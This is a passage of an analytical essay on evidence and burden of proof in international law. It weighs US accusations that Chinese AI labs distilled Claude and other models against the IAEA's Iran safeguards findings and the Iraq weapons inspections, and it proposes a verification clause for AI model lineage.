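The evidence that people at DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax queried Claude on a large scale is fairly strong. Forging the details that tied the requests to their staff would have been difficult across millions of exchanges, and nobody seems to have suggested that a third party did so. The case against StepFun and Z.AI is weaker, because Anthropic's February post names neither and the public has little evidence beyond the agencies' statements.

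The exact numbers are less reliable. Anthropic says proxy networks mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If the total of 24,000 accounts includes that network's, many of them may have served people unconnected to the three laboratories. Anthropic may have filtered out those people's requests, but it does not explain how in its post.

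Some of the companies' own traffic may also have been ordinary work. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. That could violate Anthropic's rules without giving MiniMax any training data. A neutral expert could read a random sample of the prompts and estimate how many looked like attempts to collect training data.

### Did the outputs train the named models?

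Anthropic's logs can support an inference about training, but they don't record what happened to Claude's answers after they left Anthropic's servers. Prompts that ask for written-out reasoning on thousands of similar tasks are much more useful for training than for ordinary work. The timing also fits, since MiniMax was about to release a model with the skills it had been asking Claude to show. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model is weaker evidence, because anyone using Claude for programming would also want the latest version.

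For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies also name the models that the outputs helped to train, but they give no test result or internal document to support this. The state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) complains that the advisory contains no evidence. That is a fair criticism of these particular claims, even though it comes from an interested source. The agencies may be withholding evidence to protect informants or intercepted messages.

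The accusers could have offered a lineage test without exposing anyone. DeepSeek's R1 and V3, Moonshot's K2 and MiniMax's M2 all have published weights, so a neutral laboratory could measure the exact probabilities these models assign to Claude's or GPT's answers. Shared training data could still explain a match, but the other side could at least check the evidence.

The volume of outputs does not show how important they were. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude produced 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 300 million tokens, or about 0.002 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training V3. But DeepSeek also reported using only about 800,000 examples in a late stage of training R1, and 150,000 would be almost a fifth of that. Anthropic's count also leaves out whatever DeepSeek took from other developers or took unnoticed. The agencies infer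 from the "sheer scale" of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' work, but nobody can tell which comparison is right without the training records. Benchmark scores cannot settle the question either, because, as SCSP acknowledges, they cannot separate China's own engineering progress from gains due to distillation.

Xian's argument about the 15 days has some force, because Moonshot could hardly have built K3 mainly from Fable's answers in that time. But the agencies claim only that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data. Developers usually train a large model for months on general text and then refine it on a far smaller set of examples, and Moonshot could have added Fable's answers near the end. The period may also have been longer than Xian suggested. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction on Fable 5 to 12 June,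 so some customers apparently had access before then.

### The dates for R1 and V3

The advisory's account of DeepSeek has a problem with dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those twelve models were public.

DeepSeek later released updated versions under similar names, and these explain part of the list.

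| American model | Public release | Earliest DeepSeek version it could plausibly have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | The V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | Spring 2025 | The R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1 at the very end, or V3.2 |
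| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1 at the very end, or V3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, every model in the table could have been a source for at least one DeepSeek model. The agencies' own time limit of mid-2025 is harder to reconcile with the table. Early August could loosely count as mid-2025, but 29 September, when Sonnet 4.5 was released, could not. DeepSeek could in theory have had early access to Sonnet 4.5, but it is hard to see how it would have got the model months ahead when Anthropic does not accept it as a customer.

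The most likely explanation is a drafting mistake. The agencies may have taken a list of every American model that DeepSeek queried over a longer period and attached it to the dates of an earlier campaign. Other parts of the advisory look similarly hasty. It lists Gemini 3 Pro as a source for MiniMax's M2, which came out about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro, so the agencies probably meant the later M2.1. The list for Moonshot contains both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same model. It also contains GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, so training on its outputs would not require a fraudulent account.

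None of this shows that DeepSeek is innocent. The mistakes concern which outputs went into which model, and the account logs do not depend on those details. But the mistakes would be very useful to China's lawyers, who could ask an American witness how the agencies matched each source to each product. If the witness could not explain, the judges would have good reason to disregard the lists. The agencies could repair much of the damage by publishing a corrected list with dates and exact version names.

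### Was the Chinese state responsible?

Press headlines have conflated the companies with the state, as in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The agencies were more careful in their September advisory, where they accused companies of distillation and the government only of probable awareness.

Even if a court accepted that claim in full, the companies' conduct would not be attributable to China, because awareness falls well short of instruction, direction or control. American intelligence agencies normally define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the word has that meaning here, the accusers themselves are far from certain, and their claim would fail if the charge required fully conclusive evidence.

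The agencies also do not say what Chinese officials supposedly knew. They may mean that officials knew developers trained models on each other's outputs, as everybody in the industry did by early 2025, or that officials knew DeepSeek used false accounts to do it.

After February 2026, at least, Beijing could not claim to be unaware of the accusations. Neither of the commerce ministry's two statements mentions asking the companies what they had done. An American lawyer would compare this to Corfu Channel, where Albania's failure to investigate the minefield counted against it, but the comparison would help only if China had a duty to stop the distillation. The agencies cite violations of terms of use, which are contracts between companies and their customers. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that even American export controls do not currently cover unauthorized distillation at scale. Under international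 law, the ministry's claim that the accusations have no legal basis is therefore stronger than its claim that they have no factual basis.

### Acting without a judgment

The United States does not need a court's permission to respond. Much of what it might do is retorsion, meaning acts that are unfriendly but lawful. It could protest, cancel talks or refuse visas to the companies' staff. Because such acts break no obligation, it does not have to prove that China did anything wrong. In the September advisory, the agencies recommend that American developers watch for suspicious accounts, share information, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. These steps need even less justification, because the harm from suspecting the wrong customer is that the customer gets a worse answer.

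Putting a company on an export blacklist does more harm but still requires only modest evidence. The main American blacklist is the Entity List, which restricts what anyone may send to listed companies without a licence. American regulations require officials to have reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company has acted against the country's security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so.

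In November 2026, for example, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other companies to its Entity List. The department suspected that Megaspeed might be passing advanced chips to buyers who were not allowed to have them. It began investigating in 2024 and inspected the company's premises with Singaporean police in June 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a blog post, quotes the official rule, which cites a "significant risk" that the seven companies were or would become involved in diverting chips but does not say that any diversion had taken place.

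The consequences are still serious. Suppliers now need a licence to provide the seven companies with any item subject to American export rules, and officials will presume that applications should be denied. The government did not have to notify the companies or let them comment first. One of them, Apex, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues.

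Entire countries can face restrictions on similar grounds. A few days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The stated reason was a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the requirement applies even to an honest data centre in Brazil.

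These thresholds are low partly because the government decides for itself how bad each kind of mistake would be. Wrongly listing a foreign company mainly harms that company, while missing a diversion could strengthen a rival's military. An international court would have to give more consideration to the company's state.

By the same standard, the account logs could probably support listing a company for distillation, even without proof that any output trained a particular model. A listing might not achieve much, since Z.AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, and the agencies say it distilled GPT-5.5 anyway. A listing can also break WTO rules if no exception covers it, even when it meets the low threshold in American law.

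Countermeasures carry a much greater legal risk. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state, and is lawful only because that state broke international law first. Suppose the United States closed its airports to Chinese airlines in violation of an aviation agreement, and cited distillation as the justification. Under the International Law Commission's articles, it would first have to call on China to stop and offer to negotiate, except for urgent steps to protect its rights. The measure would have to be proportionate, aimed at making China comply, and reversible as far as possible.

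The articles set no standard of proof, because a state doesn't need approval before taking a countermeasure and the test comes afterwards. In its commentary on Article 49, the Commission writes that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if it turns out to be wrong about the breach, so an honest mistake is no defence.

In 1978 France stopped the airline Pan Am from transferring passengers to a smaller plane in London on the way to Paris, and the United States responded by moving to suspend some of Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal later held that Pan Am had been within its rights and that the American countermeasure was acceptable. Both governments agreed about what Pan Am had done and argued only about what their treaty allowed. A countermeasure over distillation would be riskier for the United States because the facts are also in dispute.

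No international rule currently appears to forbid distillation. Even if DeepSeek's complete training records proved distillation, the United States could not justify violating a treaty as a lawful countermeasure. It would have to rely on another justification, such as a security exception in that treaty.

China faces the same limits. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China will take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Governments often use "countermeasures" for any retaliation, including acts that need no legal excuse, such as no longer buying something they never promised to buy. But if China broke a trade commitment in response to a blacklisting, it would have to show that the blacklisting was unlawful, and it would bear the risk of being wrong.

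## Iran's unexplained uranium and the IAEA

A court hearing State A's case would have to decide whether model N derives from model M, but a treaty can set an easier question. Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declaration. If the IAEA cannot confirm that all the material is still in peaceful use, the state may face consequences even if nobody has proved that it diverted any. Iran has been in this position since 2019, when inspectors found traces of uranium at a warehouse in Tehran.

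### What Article 19 asks

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA has been in force since May 1974. It requires Iran to keep accounts of its nuclear material, report them to the agency and let inspectors check them. The inspectors have to establish that the declared material is there and that Iran has not left anything out.

Under Article 19, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, may act if it finds that inspectors are "not able to verify" that none of the material has gone into nuclear weapons or other explosive devices. The Board can report the state to the UN Security Council, cut off the agency's technical help or suspend the state's privileges as a member. It must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

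Suppose a shop's till is $500 short at the end of the day and the cashier can't say why. The owner may take back the key to the till without proving that the cashier stole the money, but a prosecutor would have to prove the theft to convict the cashier.

Evidence can be too weak to prove that Iran diverted uranium but still strong enough to keep the IAEA from verifying that it didn't. If the Board thought there was a 30 percent chance of diversion, a court that agreed would dismiss the charge under any standard of proof, but the IAEA could hardly claim to have verified that there was no diversion.

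Under Article 19, a state does not have to disprove every rumour about it. The IAEA needs a concrete reason for doubt, because no inspectorate can be completely sure that a country the size of Iran contains no hidden uranium. At three of the four sites in the Iranian file, that reason was uranium particles found in environmental samples.

### Traces at four sites

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, reports to the Board on Iran every quarter. The most detailed account of Iran's answers is in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), which he submitted that May.

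In September 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was storing secret nuclear equipment in a warehouse in Tehran's Turquzabad district. Satellite images from November onwards showed somebody scraping the ground there. The IAEA asked about the site in January 2019, and Iran replied that it had no undeclared material or activity there.

Inspectors took samples in February and found particles of processed natural uranium. The processing was probably conversion, which turns uranium ore into chemical forms such as the gas that centrifuges enrich. Later analysis also found slightly depleted uranium and low-enriched uranium containing U-236, an isotope that forms in nuclear reactors. In November 2020 the IAEA rejected Iran's explanation for the natural uranium as "not technically credible". Iran offered no explanation for the other particles until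 2022, when it suggested, without giving evidence, that saboteurs had contaminated the site.

The IAEA also wanted to know what had happened to the shipping containers at Turquzabad. It believed workers had dismantled some there in 2018 and moved others away intact. Iran said in 2022 that it could not identify where the containers were. In August 2023, Iran said workers had dismantled all of them on site and promised to send information, but it had not done so by February 2025.

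The IAEA thinks Iran ran a small undeclared plant at Varamin for milling and converting uranium ore between 1999 and 2003. Iran did not answer questions about the site in August 2019 and refused access in January 2020. It let inspectors in after Grossi visited Tehran in August 2020, and their samples contained processed uranium. In March 2022 Iran said the plant had made sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004, and again suggested sabotage. The IAEA believes containers from Varamin ended up at a warehouse in Turquzabad. But the work it thinks Iran did at Varamin would not have produced the enriched and depleted uranium particles found in the warehouse, so it concluded that these must have come from another site, which it has not identified.

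Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, consists of an area for testing explosives and a group of support buildings. The IAEA had photographs and other information indicating that Iran may have planned to use nuclear material there in 2003. Iran did not answer the IAEA's first questions about the site and refused access in January 2020, as it had at Varamin. By then someone had demolished the support buildings, starting immediately after the IAEA told Iran about the samples from Turquzabad. When Iran later admitted inspectors, they found uranium particles there too.

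Iran said an organisation from another country had run a mine at Marivan until 1994, and that nothing had happened in the support area between then and 2018. Satellite images contradicted this. The other country told the IAEA that Iran's information did not link the mining to the uranium. In 2022 Iran suggested sabotage as the explanation, as it had for the other two sites. In 2023 it suggested instead that the particles, which were depleted uranium, came from miners' laboratory instruments and equipment. The IAEA called this "a possible explanation", according to The National (2023), and had no more questions.

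Inspectors took no new samples at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran, because Iran had levelled it in 2003 and 2004. The IAEA relied on photographs and other documents about a disc of natural uranium metal, one of ten that together weighed about 10 kilograms. It concluded that in 2003 somebody at the site had drilled the disc into flakes and treated them chemically at least twice. Iran did not reply to the questions it received in July 2019. In a note published by the state news agency, IRNA (2024), it denied that there had been any nuclear material at the site.

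| Site | IAEA's evidence | Iran's main explanation | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Natural, enriched and depleted particles; satellite images | Sabotage | Open |
| Varamin | Particles consistent with conversion; satellite images | Sodium sulphate plant; sabotage | Open |
| Marivan | Depleted particles; photographs; satellite images | Equipment from a mine | "No longer outstanding" since 2023 |
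| Lavisan-Shian | Photographs and documents about a uranium disc | No nuclear material there | "No longer outstanding" since 2022 |

The IAEA did not clear Iran when it described questions as "no longer outstanding". In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2025), Grossi wrote that the agency's assessment of Iran's activities at Marivan and Lavisan-Shian was unchanged. The agency stopped asking about Lavisan-Shian partly because Iran had supplied so little information and had levelled the ground, so more questions were unlikely to achieve anything. That was a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it also means that a state can get a question dropped by destroying the evidence.

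### What counts as "technically credible"

The IAEA does not define "technically credible" in these reports, but its reactions to Iran's answers indicate roughly what it wants. An answer has to explain what the inspectors found. The sodium sulphate explanation does not, because even if Varamin did make the salt, that would not put processed uranium in the soil. The answer must also fit the other evidence, which the claim about Marivan's empty buildings did not. And the state has to support it with something the IAEA can check. Sabotage might in principle account for all the particles, but in 2022 Iran had only asserted it.

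However, the IAEA accepted explanations that fitted the evidence without requiring Iran to prove them true. In January 2023, inspectors at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, found uranium particles enriched to 83.7 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to around 90 percent. Iran sent an explanation with data in March. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) records that the agency had no further questions because the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's account. The agency applied a similarly modest standard at Marivan, where it accepted the mine equipment as a possible explanation because it fitted the particles.

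Iran can fairly object that nobody told it beforehand how much support an explanation needs. Judge Higgins made much the same complaint about the ICJ in 2003. But the IAEA told Iran why particular answers had failed and kept asking for six years, which is more guidance than a court gives a losing party.

### A gap in the accounts

The IAEA also had a dispute with Iran that involved no secret site. For any plant, inspectors can calculate the material unaccounted for:

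$\text{unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{additions} - \text{removals}) - \text{closing stock}$

Small differences between declared and measured amounts are normal because no measurement is exact. In 2022 Iran dissolved uranium waste and metal from a Tehran laboratory, known as JHL, at a conversion plant in Isfahan. It had declared 302.7 kilograms of uranium, and the IAEA found less. Iran first said that such differences were predictable when recovering uranium from waste. In February 2024 it submitted corrected accounts for the plant, and the IAEA accepted them.

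The correction created a new problem at JHL. If the waste had contained less uranium than Iran declared in 2003 and 2004, then some of the uranium from experiments at the laboratory between 1995 and 2000 must have gone somewhere else. The IAEA told Iran in May 2024 that measurement error could not explain the difference. Iran replied that the calculation was wrong.

This evidence is strong because it comes largely from Iran's own declarations. Iran could blame saboteurs for uranium particles found in a warehouse, but not easily for figures it had submitted itself. A similar mismatch between declared and measured material started the IAEA's dispute with North Korea.

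### The assessment of May 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a single assessment of all of this. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes the main conclusion of the assessment, dated 31 May 2025, that three of the sites belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared material.

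Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) are long-standing critics of Iran's nuclear programme and urged the Board to refer the case to the Security Council, but their *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* quotes the agency's assessment at length. By their account, the IAEA connected all four sites for the first time. It thought the drilled metal from Lavisan-Shian came from about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal made at JHL, and that Iran had used it in devices that release neutrons to start a nuclear explosion. Thirteen containers held equipment and material from Varamin, and Iran had marked five of them as "essential". Iran had stored equipment or material from both Varamin and JHL at Turquzabad.

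The IAEA still could not determine what had happened to the missing uranium. Iran might have used it up, mixed it with declared material or kept it outside safeguards. The agency also found no credible indications that Iran was still running a structured secret programme. Its case was therefore fairly strong on Iran's activities around 2003 but much weaker on those in 2025.

### The Board's vote

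The Board adopted its resolution on 12 June. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted it, and 19 states voted in favour, according to MyJoyOnline. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 states abstained. Two did not vote, according to DW.

In its 2025 resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA Board found that Iran's failures to co-operate fully since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with the safeguards agreement (para. 3). It cited Iran for cleaning up sites, giving inaccurate explanations and continuing to refuse to provide early design information about new nuclear facilities. This finding concerns Iran's conduct, so Iran could have avoided it by answering the IAEA's questions properly.

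The Board also found, in line with Article 19, that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no material (para. 4). This finding is about what the IAEA knew, and it could be true of a state that had done its best to help. The Board did not find that Iran had diverted uranium to a weapon.

The Board wanted Iran to credibly explain the particles at the two unresolved sites, say where the material or contaminated equipment was now, and provide supporting documents and access for sampling (para. 7). It postponed the formal report to the Security Council. Diplomats said the Board would need a second resolution to make that report, as it had in 2006, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

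Nineteen of the Board's 35 members supported the resolution and 16 did not. Both groups may have had diplomatic reasons, because the members are governments rather than judges. A court later deciding what happened at Turquzabad should therefore give much more weight to the inspectors' samples than to the vote.

### Iran's objections

Iran had replied to the assessment on 3 June in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It called the evidence fabrications supplied by Israel, a hostile state that was also sabotaging its facilities and killing its scientists. It also said the IAEA "is not a judiciary body" and should stick to technical work.

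Intelligence from an enemy needs checking, and the IAEA had checked some of it. When Iran called the photographs of the Marivan bunkers "fabricated" in 2022, the IAEA answered that they matched satellite images and what its inspectors had seen at the site. Its inspectors also collected the uranium particles themselves at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. The tip about the warehouse is therefore no longer the main evidence that uranium was there, regardless of who supplied the tip.

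The objection is stronger at Lavisan-Shian, where the IAEA had no samples. In September 2020 and November 2021, the agency went to JHL to look for the drilled disc among similar ones. It could not identify the disc, but it also could not rule out that somebody had melted it down and recast it. Without the photographs and documents, there would be little evidence for the claim about drilling. There would also be little evidence of what Iran planned to test at Marivan, since depleted uranium dust cannot show what was planned.

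Iran also complained that some allegations were new. It said the IAEA had never asked it about gas cylinders at Varamin or told it that particles at Turquzabad matched ones from JHL. If so, Iran had only twelve days to respond to them before the vote, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to give it every reasonable opportunity. But the Board did not need the new points for its findings. Iran had known about the particles at Turquzabad since 2019 and those at Varamin since January 2021.

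Another objection was that the Board had closed the file on Iran's past work in December 2015. It had, but inspectors collected the particles in 2019 and 2020, so the Board's decision did not settle what the particles were evidence of.

Iran's most interesting objection was that it was being asked to prove a negative. It said the IAEA should not expect to find material and equipment at Turquzabad "that have never existed in the first place". If Iran is telling the truth, it cannot comply with the Board's demand to say where the material is now and will remain under suspicion indefinitely.

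According to the IAEA, the particles show that the containers held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both. Iran therefore has positive facts to supply, such as who put the containers there, what they held and where they went. This is close to Judge Yusuf's approach to the burden of proof, in which the state with better access to evidence explains its own side. Iran also has less excuse for missing records than most accused states, because its safeguards agreement requires it to keep records of its uranium.

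If saboteurs contaminated the sites, the demand for a present location would be unfair, but Iran could still produce evidence of the sabotage. It told the IAEA in May 2025 that its security services had found new clues and that documents might follow. Without those documents, the theory is hard to believe. The saboteurs would have had to plant natural, enriched and depleted uranium at Turquzabad, and some of the particles found there resembled ones the IAEA had found in Iran years earlier, which came from imported centrifuge parts. Iran also proposed sabotage at Marivan before it settled on the mine equipment explanation, so the sabotage claim looks more like a standard answer than the result of an investigation. Still, foreign agents have operated inside Iran's nuclear sites before, so the IAEA was right to ask for evidence instead of dismissing the idea.

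### After the bombing

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the Board's vote, and the United States joined nine days later. They bombed Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and its nuclear complex at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the attacks began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026).

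Iran's declared stockpile then became a bigger worry than the old uranium particles. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not verified it since the attacks.

In September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a procedure for inspectors to return to the bombed sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled the agreement after the Board passed another resolution in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That September, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council. PressTV, Iran's state broadcaster, complained about the referral in an opinion piece, *New resolution and UNSC referral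 show IAEA continues to be weaponized* (2026).

When the Board met on 19 November 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. That quarter they had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. In Reuters' account of the meeting, carried in Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of a "stonewalling strategy" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out. They warned that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning the unbroken record of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors say where material has been.

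Iran answered that its attackers wanted inspections so they could gather intelligence for the next attack. It pointed to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said blaming Iran for the gap in monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

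### Refusing access under threat

Iran's refusals in January 2020 are stronger evidence against it than those since June 2025. As with B's refusal to let anyone see N's weights, the strength of the evidence depends on how often an innocent party would also refuse. Suppose, as before, that a guilty state refuses 95 percent of the time and an innocent one, in peacetime, only 10 percent. An innocent state that expects an attack on the inspected sites might refuse 70 percent of the time. With these invented figures, a guilty state is 9.5 times as likely as an innocent one to refuse in peacetime, but only about 1.4 times as likely when an attack is expected.

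| Situation | Likelihood ratio of a refusal | Belief in diversion, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 9.5 | 70% |
| Under threat of attack | 1.4 | 25% |

Iran's fear is reasonable. The location of the enriched uranium would be very useful to anyone who wanted to destroy it, and the attackers would learn what they had missed even from a report on the known, bombed sites. The United States has a seat on the Board that receives the IAEA's reports. Albright and colleagues also report that the IAEA had conclusive evidence that Iran itself had obtained confidential agency documents. They rightly count this against Iran, but it also suggests that the agency's secrets are not very safe.

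The threat of bombing does not explain everything Iran has withheld. The IAEA has asked it to consider "technical and gradual measures", and Iran told the agency in November that even discussions about resuming inspections could not proceed. Talks about procedure seem less likely to help a bomber than access to the sites would. A judge could therefore infer a little more from Iran's refusal to discuss inspections than from its refusal to open the tunnels at Isfahan. The ICJ would probably infer little from either, since it did not treat Myanmar's non-co-operation as a separate reason for finding genocidal intent.

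Fear of attack doesn't clearly excuse Iran from its legal duties. The IAEA (2026) holds that the safeguards agreement requires Iran to report "without delay" on the affected facilities and their material. Iran Daily carried the argument that the agreement made no specific provision for wartime. Iran has also called normal inspections "materially impracticable", in the words of PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026). Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state can plead force majeure only if an event beyond its control makes performance materially impossible, not just more difficult. Iran can still report what was in a collapsed tunnel, even though inspecting the tunnel may be impossible.

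Iran's causation argument is stronger against the United States than against the IAEA. In 1927, in a dispute over a factory at Chorzów in Poland, the ICJ's predecessor wrote that a state that illegally prevents another from performing a duty cannot rely on the other's failure to perform it. If the bombing was illegal, Iran could use that principle against an American complaint about inspections. But Iran owes its safeguards duties to the IAEA, which did not carry out the bombing.

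The basic answer under Article 19 is still that the IAEA cannot verify where the uranium is, whoever is to blame. The Express Tribune's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* quotes the agency as acknowledging in February 2026 that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation" while still calling inspections "indispensable and urgent". The two statements are consistent. The Board can say it does not know what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium without treating Iran's silence as evidence that Iran is building a bomb.

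### An unexplained lineage signal

A treaty on AI models could contain a clause like Article 19. Each state would declare its large models and their sources, and an inspectorate could act if it could not verify that a model had no undeclared link to another party's controlled model. It would be enough that N contained a sign of M that B could not explain, and A would no longer have to prove that N derives from M.

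Suppose the inspectorate finds a trace of M's training order in N. It would follow the IAEA's practice by sending B the result and asking for an explanation. B might say that both companies used the same web pages. That explanation would not be technically credible, because training on the same text would not reproduce the random order in which M's developer used it.

B might instead say that the company built N on a third firm's open model, and supply the download record. The inspectors could then test the open model. If it contained the same trace, B's explanation would be credible, and the inspectors would have a new question for the third firm. They would not need proof that the company had acted in good faith, just as the IAEA did not make Iran prove which instrument had left the dust at Marivan.

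Sabotage deserves more attention here than it did in Iran. If the signal is a watermark, A's agents could have posted M's marked text on thousands of web pages and waited for the company to collect it, which would be far easier than smuggling three kinds of uranium into a warehouse. The inspectorate should ask for the company's records of which pages it collected and when, and check web archives for the marked text.

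If B had no good answer, the inspectorate should report that it could not verify N's origin, not that N derives from M. An inability to verify could justify closer inspections or a refusal to certify N for sensitive uses. It would not justify the sanctions that might follow proof of theft, because an innocent developer might be no better able than a guilty one to explain the match.

This makes the test's quality very important, especially if inspectors screen hundreds of models and some match by chance. The clause should apply only to signals from a test with a reliable guarantee, and only after a second laboratory has repeated the result. The treaty should also require the inspectorate to close a file if it finds no further evidence within a fixed period.

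### What the analogy lacks

The IAEA started with the uranium inventories Iran had been declaring for decades, which inspectors could compare with one another and with their own measurements. No state declares its AI models to an international body. Even if states did, inspectors could not do a calculation like the one that exposed the gap at JHL, because uranium that leaves one building has to be somewhere else, while copying M removes nothing from its developer.

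The IAEA also has agreed ways of taking samples. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths, seal the samples in bags and record who handles them. Scraping the ground at Turquzabad and demolishing buildings at Marivan did not remove every particle. Model developers and governments have not agreed on such a procedure for N, so B could replace the suspicious version with a retrained one before the inspectors arrived.

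Nuclear samples then go to a network of laboratories, in several countries, that the IAEA approves and regularly tests. Each sample has a code number, so the analysts do not know where it comes from. Tests for model lineage come mostly from individual research groups, which choose their own comparison models and thresholds. Two groups could test N honestly and disagree, and no recognised body could say which was wrong.

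The most basic difference is that uranium is a physical substance. A particle containing U-236 carries a record of its time in a reactor that nobody can edit, and a forger would need real nuclear material to imitate it. Anyone who has a file of weights can copy it perfectly, alter it or delete it, and a forger with a stolen copy of M could make a model that convincingly appears related to M. The Board could reasonably ask Iran where the uranium from Turquzabad is now. If B's company had copied M's weights, there might be one copy or a hundred, and even an honest government might be unable to count them.

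## Iraq, North Korea and Syria compared

The IAEA can report that it doesn't know where Iran's enriched uranium is without accusing Iran of building a bomb. The American and British governments were less careful in 2003, when they concluded that Iraq still had weapons it could not account for. Investigators searched Iraq after the invasion, so it is an unusually good test of whether a failure to account for weapons is evidence of hiding them.

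### Iraq's missing weapons

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in *Resolution 687 (1991)*. The resolution required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it had and where.

In 1991 Iraq declared only some of its banned weapons. That summer it secretly destroyed many of the undeclared ones, with no inspectors present and few records. It also hid a biological weapons programme until 1995. In August of that year Hussein Kamel, a defector who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. He seems to have been largely right, but the inspectors could not confirm it, and Iraq had been lying to them for four years.

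The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441*, adopted in November 2002, gave Iraq 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete" declaration of its weapons programmes. It also decided that Iraq was already in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. The burden was therefore on Iraq to show that it had disarmed, but the Council did not say how much proof would be enough.

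Iraq submitted its declaration in December. According to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*, inspectors told the Council that it contained little new information, and US Secretary of State Colin Powell called its gaps "another material breach". According to a later draft resolution published by CBS News, the Council's rule covered false statements or omissions in the declaration *and* a failure to co-operate, so an omission alone was arguably not a material breach.

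The largest gap in Iraq's account concerned 6,500 chemical bombs, which would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq had declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but inspectors then obtained an Iraqi air force document indicating that it had dropped only 13,000. Nobody had seen the other 6,500. They might have been in a bunker, but Iraq might also have destroyed them in 1991, or a clerk might have miscounted during the war.

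Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led the UN inspectors, reported to the Security Council on 14 February 2003. By then his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far* (2003), and had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions. In the UN transcript, Blix says of the missing items that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but that the possibility is not excluded. He says that if they do not exist, Iraq should present credible evidence of that. Al Bawaba's *Blix, ElBaradei in Security Council* quotes him as adding that it was not the inspectors' job to find this evidence.

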